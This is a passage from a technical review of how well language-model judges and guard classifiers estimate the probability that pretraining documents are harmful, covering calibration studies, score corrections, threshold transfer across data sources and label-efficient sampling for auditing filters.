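Models that judge other models' answers are also overconfident. Tian and colleagues tested 14 judges on 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one subtly wrong. Each judge picked the answer it thought was better and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. ECE ranged from 0.12 for Qwen3-235B to 0.74 for Mistral-Nemo. GPT-4o was right on half the pairs and had an ECE of 0.39. These figures may exaggerate the problem. Mistral-Nemo was right on only 20% of the pairs, though guessing would get 50%, so the scoring probably counts something other than a wrong choice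 as an error.

### Confidence in an answer and probability of harm

Nearly all of these studies measure how confident a model is that its own answer is right, but a pipeline needs the probability that a document is harmful. If a judge gives a verdict with confidence c, the implied probability of harm is c when the verdict is "harmful" and 1 − c when it is "benign".

Confidences of 95 and 100 are among the most common in Dai and Wang's data. If the judge calls a document benign, they correspond to harm probabilities of 5% and 0%. With H = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the revise threshold is 0.8%, so the pipeline would rewrite a document at 5% and keep one at 0%. The two confidences are adjacent steps on the judge's usual scale, and none of its usual confidences gives a harm probability close to the threshold.

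Clustering is also not necessarily a fault when a judge estimates harm. In a corpus where 2.4% of documents are harmful, a good judge should put most documents close to zero, whereas a model that gets a fifth of its answers wrong shouldn't state 100 on two-thirds of them. The judge of harm needs to distinguish documents with a 0.1% chance of harm from those with a 1% chance. Question-answering tests provide little evidence of this ability, because they contain few groups of answers with error rates that low.

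*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports experiments from 2026 in which six open models were up to 26% more confident in an answer when they had written it themselves. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence. A judge reads text written by someone else, so its stated probability of harm may not have this bias. But if the prompt asks for a verdict and then for a confidence in it, the judge is rating its own answer, so it is probably safer to ask directly for the probability that the document is harmful.

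*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested probabilities of this more direct kind. The models read a short description and stated how likely a hypothesis about it was, before and after learning one more fact. In all 15 set-ups in the main tests, the stated probabilities moved an average of 16 to 29 percentage points in the right direction. Stated probabilities about a text can therefore respond to evidence. The dataset has no true probabilities to compare with, so the experiment can't show whether the models were calibrated.

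### What studies of harm have found

There is little direct evidence on stated probabilities of harm. A handful of studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant, but they use chat messages, model replies and short statements rather than web documents. None seems to have tested a language model's stated probabilities on a pretraining corpus with a realistic base rate. The closest work is Minder and colleagues' audit of a small classifier's severity scores.

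*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) has the most detailed comparison. Six general-purpose open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, decided whether to flag about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks and stated their confidence from 1 to 10. Half the items were harmful. Hu also recorded the probability each model assigned to its verdict token.

The stated confidences had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the token probabilities for every model, at 0.04 to 0.19 compared with 0.13 to 0.37. But for every model, the token probabilities were better at ranking verdicts by how likely they were to be wrong. Token probabilities are therefore the better choice for developers who have labels to fit a correction, because a correction can fix the probability values but not the ranking.

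Fitting a single temperature per model cut the ECE of the token probabilities by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Temperature scaling worked better here than for the six-score judge because the models were overconfident and half the items were harmful. On a corpus where harm is rare, the developer would probably also need the shift that Platt scaling adds.

A judge could have a low ECE and still make many errors. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE for stated confidence, 0.04, but missed 54% of the harmful items. After Hu set aside the least confident half of its verdicts, 25% of the rest were still wrong. For Gemma-2-9B, the same step cut the error rate from 17% to 8%. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items. Its token probabilities had an ECE of 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on benign ones, and the benign figure is the relevant one for a corpus that is almost entirely benign.

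On six of the benchmarks, Hu tested four guard models, which developers train specifically to screen chats for harmful content. All four raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, and their ECE averaged 0.13, compared with 0.21 for the general-purpose models. But Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of the harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. Hu cites an earlier audit of nine guard models that also found overconfidence.

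*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares guard models too. The best average ECE among them was 0.09, and two of the most accurate guards, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, had less reliable confidence. *ProbGuard* (2026) trains a guard to output a calibrated risk, but its targets come from the output distributions of chat models, so even a well-calibrated risk may not match how often people would find a text harmful.

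A guard's score can also depend on wording. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) shows that safety scores vary between paraphrases, especially in smaller guards. Two equally harmful pages may therefore fall on different sides of a threshold. The wording of the question matters too. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the main type of error reversed in four of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

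*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on scores at a strict threshold. It compares two guards that screen a chatbot's replies, some of which involve images. One has 3 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The other is a 2-billion-parameter classifier that outputs a single probability of harm. For the reasoning guard, 99.8% of the verdict probabilities were at zero or one, and the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall when the false positive rate had to be 1%. The classifier's probabilities took intermediate values and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.043, or 0.015 after fitting one temperature.

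A likely explanation is that once a model has written "this is harmful", its verdict is already settled, and the verdict's token probability mostly measures whether it matches what the model has just written. But reasoning doesn't always have this effect. In Hu's test, a model trained to reason (R1-Distill-Llama-8B) had an ECE of 0.11 for its token probabilities after reasoning, the lowest of any general-purpose model with that measurement.

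### Ways to get a finer score

The table shows the effects researchers measured for several ways of getting more information out of a judge. These effects are not directly comparable, because the tasks and measures differ.

| Change | Task | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weight each possible number by its token probability (Merdjanovska and colleagues) | Classifying text | 2.3 points more area under the accuracy-rejection curve |
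| Use the verdict's token probability instead of stated confidence (Hu) | Flagging harmful text | Better ranking of errors for all six models, but ECE higher by 0.03 to 0.18 |
| Ask ten times and count the verdicts (Tian and colleagues) | Choosing the better answer | Mean ECE of 0.35, against 0.33 for stated confidence |
| Take a majority vote of several judges (Tian and colleagues) | Choosing the better answer | Accuracy of 80% and ECE of 0.11, against 77% and 0.12 for the best single judge |
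| Use a scale from 0 to 20 (Dai and Wang) | Answering questions | ECE lower by 0.02 to 0.04 |
| Train a small classifier (Na) | Screening chatbot replies | ECE of 0.04, with scores across the range |

**Token probabilities** are the cheapest improvement for a judge that already runs. When a model writes a number, it assigns a probability to every number it could have written. Instead of taking the one it writes, the developer can take the average:

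score = Σ k × p(k),

where p(k) is the probability of writing the number k. Suppose a judge would write 0 for two documents. For one, it puts 99.9% on 0 and 0.1% on 10, which gives a score of 0.01. For the other, it puts 92% on 0, 7% on 10 and 1% on 50, which gives 1.2. The written scores are identical, but the averages put the documents in a different order, and that is the distinction the revise threshold needs.

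Merdjanovska and colleagues used accuracy-rejection curves, which show how accuracy rises as a classifier declines more of its least confident cases. They found that these curves are unreliable when many cases have the same confidence. Such a curve has only a few points, and the choice of how to draw the line between them was enough to move repeated sampling between first and last place among the methods.

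*Video-SafetyBench* (2025) applies the same averaging to harm. Qwen2.5-72B rates a model's output from 1 to 5, the score is the average of the five possible ratings weighted by their token probabilities, and the researchers choose the threshold that best matches human judgments. The method requires access to token probabilities, which some companies don't provide. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (2026) reports that training a model to follow instructions pushes those probabilities towards zero and one. The averages may therefore differ less than one would like.

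**Repeated samples** work well for some tasks and badly for others. The same study of long-form answers found that the most reliable measure it tested was how often a model repeats an answer. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, counting ten verdicts lowered ECE for five of the 14 judges and raised it for nine. Hu found that agreement between samples was worse than token probabilities at ranking errors.

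One reason may be that a yes-or-no verdict seldom changes. When Na had the reasoning guard write its reasoning again, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed. Averaging ten verdicts also allows only 11 possible scores, and the lowest above zero is 10%. Averaging ten stated probabilities would allow finer steps, but a judge that writes 0 every time would still average 0. If the judge had to reread the document for each sample, taking ten samples would raise the cost of judging the corpus from $37,500 to $375,000 at the prices Clarke quotes.

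A variant asks the model for several estimates in a single reply. Jhang reports that Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found in 2023 that asking GPT-4 for four candidate answers with probabilities lowered its calibration error on two datasets and raised it on a third. Stated confidences were already clustering in 2024, when Xiong and colleagues reported that most fell between 80 and 100%. Jhang had models give five weighted estimates and averaged them. This reduced the share of answers at the ends of the scale in all 15 set-ups, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. In most of them it also made the probabilities respond less to new evidence, by up to 13.7 points.

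Using several judges improved accuracy most when another model read all their verdicts and reasons before deciding. Tian and colleagues got 86% of the pairs right, with an ECE of 0.06, when Qwen3-235B made the final decision, but only 50%, with an ECE of 0.44, when GPT-4o did. The choice of model therefore matters more than the method.

These pairs had objectively correct answers, but judges of harm may share a mistaken standard. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025) found that large models' harmfulness ratings agreed with each other but not with those of students or experts. Averaging such judges would reduce their individual noise but leave the shared error, and their agreement could make the developer overconfident. Each extra judge also requires another pass over the corpus.

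**A different scale** is easy to try. Dai and Wang found that all six models separated right from wrong answers better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. The gain was small, and it comes from the same paper as the doubtful AUROCs. Two models whose token probabilities they examined put over 90% of the probability on multiples of five with the 0 to 100 scale, and under 70% with the 0 to 20 scale. Irregular scales such as 3 to 38 made the ratings worse and led some models to answer outside the range.

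A scale from 0 to 20 is too coarse for rare harm because its first step above zero stands for 5%. A correction can change the probability assigned to each score, but it can't separate documents that all scored 0. A scale with steps such as 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would have values near the thresholds, but none of these studies tested one.

A small fine-tuned classifier is probably the best choice for a developer who has enough labels. It gives a continuous score, so documents rarely tie. It is also much faster than a judge that writes out its reasoning. Na's classifier took 0.07 seconds per verdict, compared with ten seconds for the reasoning guard. In Anthropic's experiment, adding a prompted judge removed the benefit of the fine-tuned classifier, which also supports this choice.

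The drawback of a classifier is that it needs many labelled examples. Na trained on about 123,000, and a classifier's score may still rank documents no better than chance in the part of the range where it saw few harmful examples. One option is to have a large model label the training set, but the classifier would then learn that model's mistakes. Whichever judge the developer uses, they can check its ranking where it matters most by labelling a few thousand of its lowest-scoring documents and comparing how often harm turns up in the upper and lower halves of that group. If the two rates are the same, no revise threshold within the group will help.

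## Whether a correction or threshold still works on new data

A developer can label perhaps a few thousand documents, while the corpus may contain a billion pages from thousands of sites in dozens of languages. The first view fails if a score of 60 means something different in the corpus than in the labelled sample. The second fails if harmful documents are more common just below the threshold in the corpus than in the sample. The other two views depend less on the sample, because one relies on training runs that use the filtered corpus itself, and the other on revising that takes very few resources, so the revise threshold can be too low without much harm. People who expect corrections and thresholds to work well on new data therefore have more reason to prefer the first two views.

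### Corrections borrowed from another task

The most direct test is in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), which used 13 language models as judges. Each judge read a question, a reference answer and a small model's answer, then wrote a number from 0 to 1 for how correct the small model's answer was. The questions came from eight domains, including school mathematics, reading comprehension, summarisation and code.

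For each judge, Afrin and Shihab fitted a correction on one domain and tested it on another. The primary set has 448 of these transfers, from eight judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters and 56 ordered pairs of domains. Five newer judges and a second set of answers bring the total to 1,176. The table covers the primary transfers, and its last column counts those where the correction gave a worse Brier score than the raw scores did.

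| Correction | Where the labels came from | Mean change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | One other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | One other domain | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | All seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling plus base-rate correction | One other domain | +0.023 | 49% |
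| Temperature scaling | 16 labels from the target domain | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 16 labels from the target domain | −0.136 | 12% |

The source of the labels mattered more than their number. Platt scaling did harm almost three times as often with 24 labels from another domain as with 16 from the target domain. These rates are uncertain because there were so few judges and domains (the 95% intervals are 18 to 48% and 0 to 31%). But the gap reappeared when a second model wrote the answers, with harm in 24% of cases using labels from another domain and 11% using labels from the target domain.

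Temperature scaling's lead over Platt scaling probably doesn't hold when harmful documents are rare. The raw scores had a mean Brier score of 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always stating 50%. Temperature scaling can repair such scores by pushing them towards 50%, and even its best result works out at 0.243, hardly better than always stating 50%. In a corpus where 2% of documents are harmful, pushing every probability towards 50% would leave most of them far too high.

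Applying a correction fitted on another domain was riskier for better judges. For four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whose raw Brier score was 0.299, Platt scaling from another domain did harm in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the Brier score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling on 16 labels from the target domain lowered it by 0.052 and never did harm. The Claude result covers only one judge and 56 transfers, so it is suggestive at best.

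The difference in accuracy between two domains, which for a pipeline would be a difference in base rate, only weakly predicted whether a correction would transfer. Its correlation with the change that Platt scaling made to the Brier score was 0.25, and 0.09 with the second set of answers. Afrin and Shihab also derived a statistical test designed to reject bad corrections. In simulations it rejected none of them with 256 labels per domain and 13% with 1,024, so the labels are better used to fit a new correction.

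The experiment is limited because each domain had only 40 questions, most of the judges were small, and they assessed answers rather than harm. The success with 16 labels is least likely to carry over to judging harm, because 16 random documents from a source where harm is rare will usually include no harmful ones.

### How better probabilities can lead to worse decisions

Afrin and Shihab also tested a decision rule fixed in advance. The system accepted an answer if its stated probability of being correct was at least 0.5, and otherwise abstained, with a loss of 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on the seven other domains pushed many scores below 0.5, which cut the share of answers accepted from 74% to 37% and raised the expected loss from 0.507 to 0.728. They don't state the loss for a wrong acceptance, so the fall in acceptance is easier to interpret than the rise in expected loss.

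The same thing can happen at the revise threshold, which was 0.83% in the worked example. Suppose 1% of the documents scored 10 in a new source are harmful. With the raw score of 10%, the pipeline correctly rewrites them. A borrowed correction lowers the 10% to 0.5%, which is much closer to the truth and gives a better Brier score. But the pipeline now keeps the documents, and the expected cost of each rises from 0.17 to 0.20. The developer should therefore judge a borrowed correction by the expected cost of its decisions on labelled documents from the new source.

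### Harm classifiers on a second benchmark

Some evidence on judging harm comes from vision-language models, which read images as well as text. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) had seven such models label items as safe or unsafe and recorded the probability of the "unsafe" token. They fitted corrections on one benchmark and applied them to another.

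| Score | ECE on the first benchmark | ECE on the second |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 15 wordings of the prompt, no correction | 0.109 | 0.163 |
| Best single wording, corrected | 0.042 | 0.133 |
| Average over 15 wordings, corrected | 0.049 | 0.097 |

Corrections fitted on the first benchmark lost much of their accuracy on the second but still beat the uncorrected average. Thresholds transferred less well. Those chosen to flag 5% of safe items on the first benchmark flagged between 2.6% and 27% on the second, depending on the model. At the high end of that range, about a quarter of an almost entirely benign corpus could be rewritten instead of a twentieth.

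Rewording the prompt without changing the task made the same item's score vary, with an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30. A developer who edits the prompt therefore has to set the threshold again. Averaging over 15 wordings helps but requires 15 times as many judgments. Averaging over three gave about 60% of the benefit on another measure, log loss.

If a judge's scores no longer rank items correctly on new data, a new threshold won't fix the problem and the developer needs a different judge. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) distinguishes this failure, ranking collapse, from threshold shift, where the scores move but keep their order. It tested simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. On a second benchmark, a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign items flagged up to 79.5%. Even with a threshold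 chosen using the second benchmark's own labels, the classifiers caught 7 to 15% of harmful items, compared with 34 to 89% for classifiers trained on that benchmark.

Thresholds can transfer much better between similar tasks. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on one test of factual accuracy in long answers and applied them to another. Error rates were somewhat worse than on the first test but stayed broadly in line with their targets. A threshold set on English news sites may likewise work well enough on English magazines.

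### Three ways a corpus can differ from the sample

Whether a developer can adapt a correction without new labels depends on what has changed.

**Covariate shift** is a change in the mix of documents, while a document with any given text is as likely to be harmful as before. In the earlier example, a score of 10 meant 1% because half of the labelled documents with that score came from encyclopedias (0.1% harmful) and half from forums (1.9%). If forums supply only a tenth of the documents with that score in the full corpus, the right figure is 0.28%, and the pipeline should keep them instead of rewriting them. The developer can work this out by counting sources, without any new labels. In general, each labelled document gets the weight

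w(x) = (frequency of documents like x in the corpus) / (frequency of documents like x in the sample).

Weighting works only if the sample includes every kind of document in the corpus. Labelled English news articles, for example, can't be weighted to represent Polish forum posts. When Afrin and Shihab simulated a covariate shift, weighting lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, as good as with the true weights. It changed nothing on their real domains, because the questions in different domains had so little in common that a simple classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly.

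**Label shift** is a change in the base rate of harmful documents without a change in what harmful or benign documents look like. For example, a new crawl might include three times as many copies of the same scam pages. The procedure of Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker estimates the new base rate from unlabelled scores. In a simulated label shift, it improved the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, while using the true base rates instead improved it to 0.173. On the real domains, the procedure made results worse in 49% of transfers, and in 59% with the second set of answers.

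That can happen when **the meaning of the score changes**. Suppose the six-score judge scores medical journals one step too high, so that pages it would elsewhere score 0 get 10, those it would score 10 get 30, and so on, with 95 staying at 95. Suppose also that the true base rate is still 2.4%. The label-shift procedure cannot represent such a change, so it attributes the higher scores to more harm and estimates a base rate of 26%. The pipeline then discards 30% of the journals. It would discard 7% without the base-rate correction and 3% with correct probabilities.

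In general, no method can correct for a change in what a score means without new labels. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a source whose documents all look alike and get the same score. Either 25% or 75% of them are harmful, and nothing in the unlabelled text shows which. Any probability the correction gives is therefore wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of the two cases. When they simulated this kind of change, every method they tried left the Brier score at about 0.31.

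A web corpus will probably contain all three kinds of shift. Unlabelled scores don't reliably show which one dominates, because more scam pages, more forums and an overcautious judge can all raise the share of high scores. Labels from the new source are the most reliable way to tell them apart.

### One threshold for every kind of document

A threshold that is right on average can be too lax for one group and too strict for another. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (July 2026), Salem, Pontes and colleagues showed what happens when the mix of groups changes after the threshold is set. Their models answered school science questions and abstained when their confidence was too low. The team set one threshold on an equal mix of easy, medium and hard questions, aiming for errors on at most 10% of the answers given. They then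 tested it on a mix in which half the questions were hard.

| Model | Trials above 10% errors, one threshold | Trials above 10% errors, one threshold per difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% |

These percentages are the share of trials in which the overall error rate, not the rate within each group, exceeded 10%. Qwen's threshold also failed in 11% of trials when the mix stayed the same, so the harder mix accounts for most but not all of the failures. Gemma's confidence scores were poor at ranking its answers, and separate thresholds can't fix that.

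Salem and colleagues defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, so it is less surprising that a threshold on confidence failed. When difficulty was defined by another model's confidence, Qwen's single threshold failed in 31% of trials and its separate thresholds failed in 2%.

A borrowed threshold can also be too strict. When Salem and colleagues moved a threshold from a harder exam to the science questions, Llama answered only 29% of them, and the other two models answered none. In the pipeline, this would mean flagging nearly everything. With 25 labels from the science questions, Llama's new threshold couldn't meet the guarantee. With 100 labels it let Llama answer 56% of the questions, and with 500 labels 70%. Changing the prompt can instead make a threshold too loose. When they asked Qwen to reason first, the old threshold gave 20% errors, twice the limit, but a more formal wording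 made almost no difference.

Setting a separate threshold for each group of documents multiplies the number of labels needed. Showing that at most 1% of the kept documents in one group are harmful takes at least 299 labels. Nine languages and four kinds of site make 36 groups, which need at least 10,764 labels in total. If the guarantee has to hold for all 36 groups at once, Bonferroni's correction raises the minimum to 655 labels per group, or 23,580 in total.

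Arranging the groups in a hierarchy can save labels. If Polish forums have too few labels for their own threshold, they can use the one for all Polish pages. Salem and colleagues point out that the documents left for the broader threshold are those that no narrower threshold has accepted, and that these tend to be harder. They therefore set the broader threshold on those documents alone. With their full method, Qwen answered only 48% of questions instead of 85%.

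Some developers already set filter thresholds separately for each language. *Apertus* (2025), an open language model project, trained a toxicity classifier for each of nine languages and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual web corpus, sets the thresholds for its text-quality rules, such as average word length, from each language's own statistics. The project trained many models to find which way of adapting the rules worked best.

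Removing a fixed share works even when classifiers use different parts of the scale, but it ignores differences in base rate. Suppose that 1% of Dutch pages and 8% of Portuguese pages were toxic. If we removed 5% of each, at least four in five of the discarded Dutch pages would be harmless, and at least three in eight toxic Portuguese pages would stay in the corpus.

Language and website are convenient groups because the developer usually knows both for every page, whereas grouping by topic takes another classifier. Splitting the data into groups justifies the extra labels only if it changes what the pipeline does. If 2% of the documents scored 30 are harmful in one source and 6% in another, the pipeline in the worked example rewrites both, so the two sources can share one table for that score. Medical journals that the judge scores one step too high need their own table.

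### When the threshold comes from the same labels

A threshold can miss its target even if the corpus is exactly like the sample. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, examined a published rule that chooses the most permissive threshold at which

errors + 1 ≤ limit × number accepted.

The extra 1 does not always keep the error rate within the limit. In an example Wang and colleagues constructed with 25 labels and a 20% limit, they calculated an exact error rate of 20.8% among accepted cases, because the rule sometimes picks a threshold that passed by luck.

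Their remedy, published in November 2026, begins with a strict threshold that passes a test on separate labels. The developer may then loosen it by a limited number of places in the ranking, and the strict threshold's safety margin covers the risk of the extra cases. On a set of common-sense questions with a 20% limit, loosening the threshold raised the share that Qwen2.5-32B answered from 67% to 78%, with 7.8% errors. Under the original rule, the model answered nearly every question, with 16% errors, so the guarantee meant answering fewer questions.

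In this example, reusing the labels made a difference of less than one percentage point, whereas changing the prompt in Salem and colleagues' experiment raised the error rate to twice the permitted level. A developer with a limited budget should probably worry about unfamiliar sources first.

### Which documents to label

A random sample is the simplest way to learn about a new source, but it contains few harmful documents. Labelling only flagged documents, as in the audit for *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, finds many more but misses any harmful documents the judge didn't flag.

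Stratified sampling avoids both problems. The developer divides the corpus into score bands, labels a random sample from each, and weights each label by the number of documents it represents, which is the inverse of a document's chance of selection. The next table applies the method to a million documents scored by the six-score judge, with 1,000 labels.

| Score | Documents | Labelled | Weight | Harmful in the sample | Estimated harmful in the corpus |
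|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700,000 | 400 | 1,750 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 or 30 | 230,000 | 250 | 920 | 5 | 4,600 |
| 60, 85 or 95 | 70,000 | 350 | 200 | 94 | 18,800 |

The weighted estimate is 23,400 harmful documents, or 2.3%, close to the true 2.4%. Without the weights, the developer would conclude that 99 of 1,000 documents, or 9.9%, were harmful. If the pipeline flagged only documents scoring 60 or above, it would miss an estimated 4,600 of the 23,400 harmful documents, or 20%. Without the weights, that estimate would be 5 of 99, or 5%.

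This sample estimates the base rate as precisely as a random sample of about 2,900 documents would. It is weakest in the lowest band, where finding no harmful documents among 400 is still compatible with a rate of up to 0.75%, or about 5,200 harmful documents. A developer who mainly wants to know what the pipeline misses should label extra documents from that band.

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested the method in a simulation of a classifier for rare paragraphs about wages. With 60 labels from each of ten score bands, the spread of the recall estimate fell from 0.034 to 0.014. The spread of the precision estimate fell much less, from 0.045 to 0.036.

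This works even with a poor judge. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that a poor classifier makes the estimate less efficient but can't bias it, because a person decides each label.

A developer can also vary the chance of selection from one document to the next. At the image-sharing company Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, select posts with a probability proportional to

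views × (risk score^γ + ε),

then divide each result by that probability. The small constant ε gives posts with very low scores some chance of selection, and γ sets how strongly the sample favours high scores. For a training corpus, the number of tokens could replace views. With γ = 1, the share of violating posts in the samples was 6 to 11 times as high as when they sampled by views alone.

Favouring high scores too strongly when sampling makes the estimate less precise. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, confidence intervals were 2.9 times as wide at γ = 4 as at γ = 1, because each violating post with a low score carries a very large weight and the estimate depends on whether the sample happens to include one. When they simulated a risk score that had become worse at separating violating posts from the rest, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but the intervals grew by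 up to 63%. A correction or threshold would fail much more badly, so sampling is one of the safest uses for a score on unfamiliar data.

Combining bands with score-based selection is safer still when nobody knows how good the score is. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) estimated the error rates of deployed classifiers this way. On a breast cancer dataset with 50 labels, selection by score alone was slightly less efficient than random sampling, but the combination was 1.65 times as efficient. On images of handwritten digits with a 1% error rate, it was nine times as efficient with 100 labels. On another digits dataset, selection by score alone did better than the combination.

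### What the flagged share says about the base rate

Sometimes the developer already has labels from an earlier sample and wants the base rate of a new crawl without labelling more. The Rogan-Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening, does this using two error rates of the judge. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of benign documents that the judge leaves unflagged. Then

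harmful share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend this formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026, first released in November 2025) for studies in which a language model grades answers. The formula comes from taking the equation for the number of documents a judge flags, rightly and wrongly, and solving it for the base rate.

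Suppose the judge flags 5% of a crawl and has a sensitivity of 90%. If its specificity is 97%, the harmful share is (0.05 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03) = 2.3%. If its specificity is 95%, the harmful share is zero, because false positives alone would account for every flag. Sensitivity matters far less. With specificity at 97%, any sensitivity from 80% to 100% gives a harmful share between 2.1% and 2.6%.

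The specificity estimate therefore has to be very precise. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected share as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where p is the flagged share of n documents, θ is the corrected share, q₀ and q₁ are specificity and sensitivity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled benign and harmful documents. When θ is small, the term with q₀ dominates. Their rule for dividing the labels gives about ten benign documents for each harmful one in this example. With 500 benign and 50 harmful labels, the 95% interval around 2.3% runs from about 0.6% to 4.0%.

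Labelling 550 random documents from the new crawl would give an interval of about 1.3 percentage points either way instead of 1.7. Lee and colleagues similarly found that using the labels directly beat the correction for all seven judges they tried on a benchmark of chatbot answers. The correction is therefore most useful when the labels already exist and the developer wants to track many crawls. It estimates only the total, so it can't be used to identify which flagged documents are harmful.

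The correction still works if the labelled sample and the crawl have different base rates, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Lee and colleagues show that several other corrections become biased in this case. But if the judge's error rates change too, the result can be badly wrong. For example, with the judge's error rates on the test pages in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, the formula puts the harmful share of Common Crawl at −2.6%. A result too far below zero to be sampling noise shows that the error rates are different on the new data, but they can also be different when the result is plausible.

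Dobi and colleagues guard against this by estimating the error rates on posts sampled the same way as the ones they count. When the measured rate suddenly rises, they have the judge relabel the same posts, and they send the posts that most affect the estimate to human experts before accepting the rise as real.
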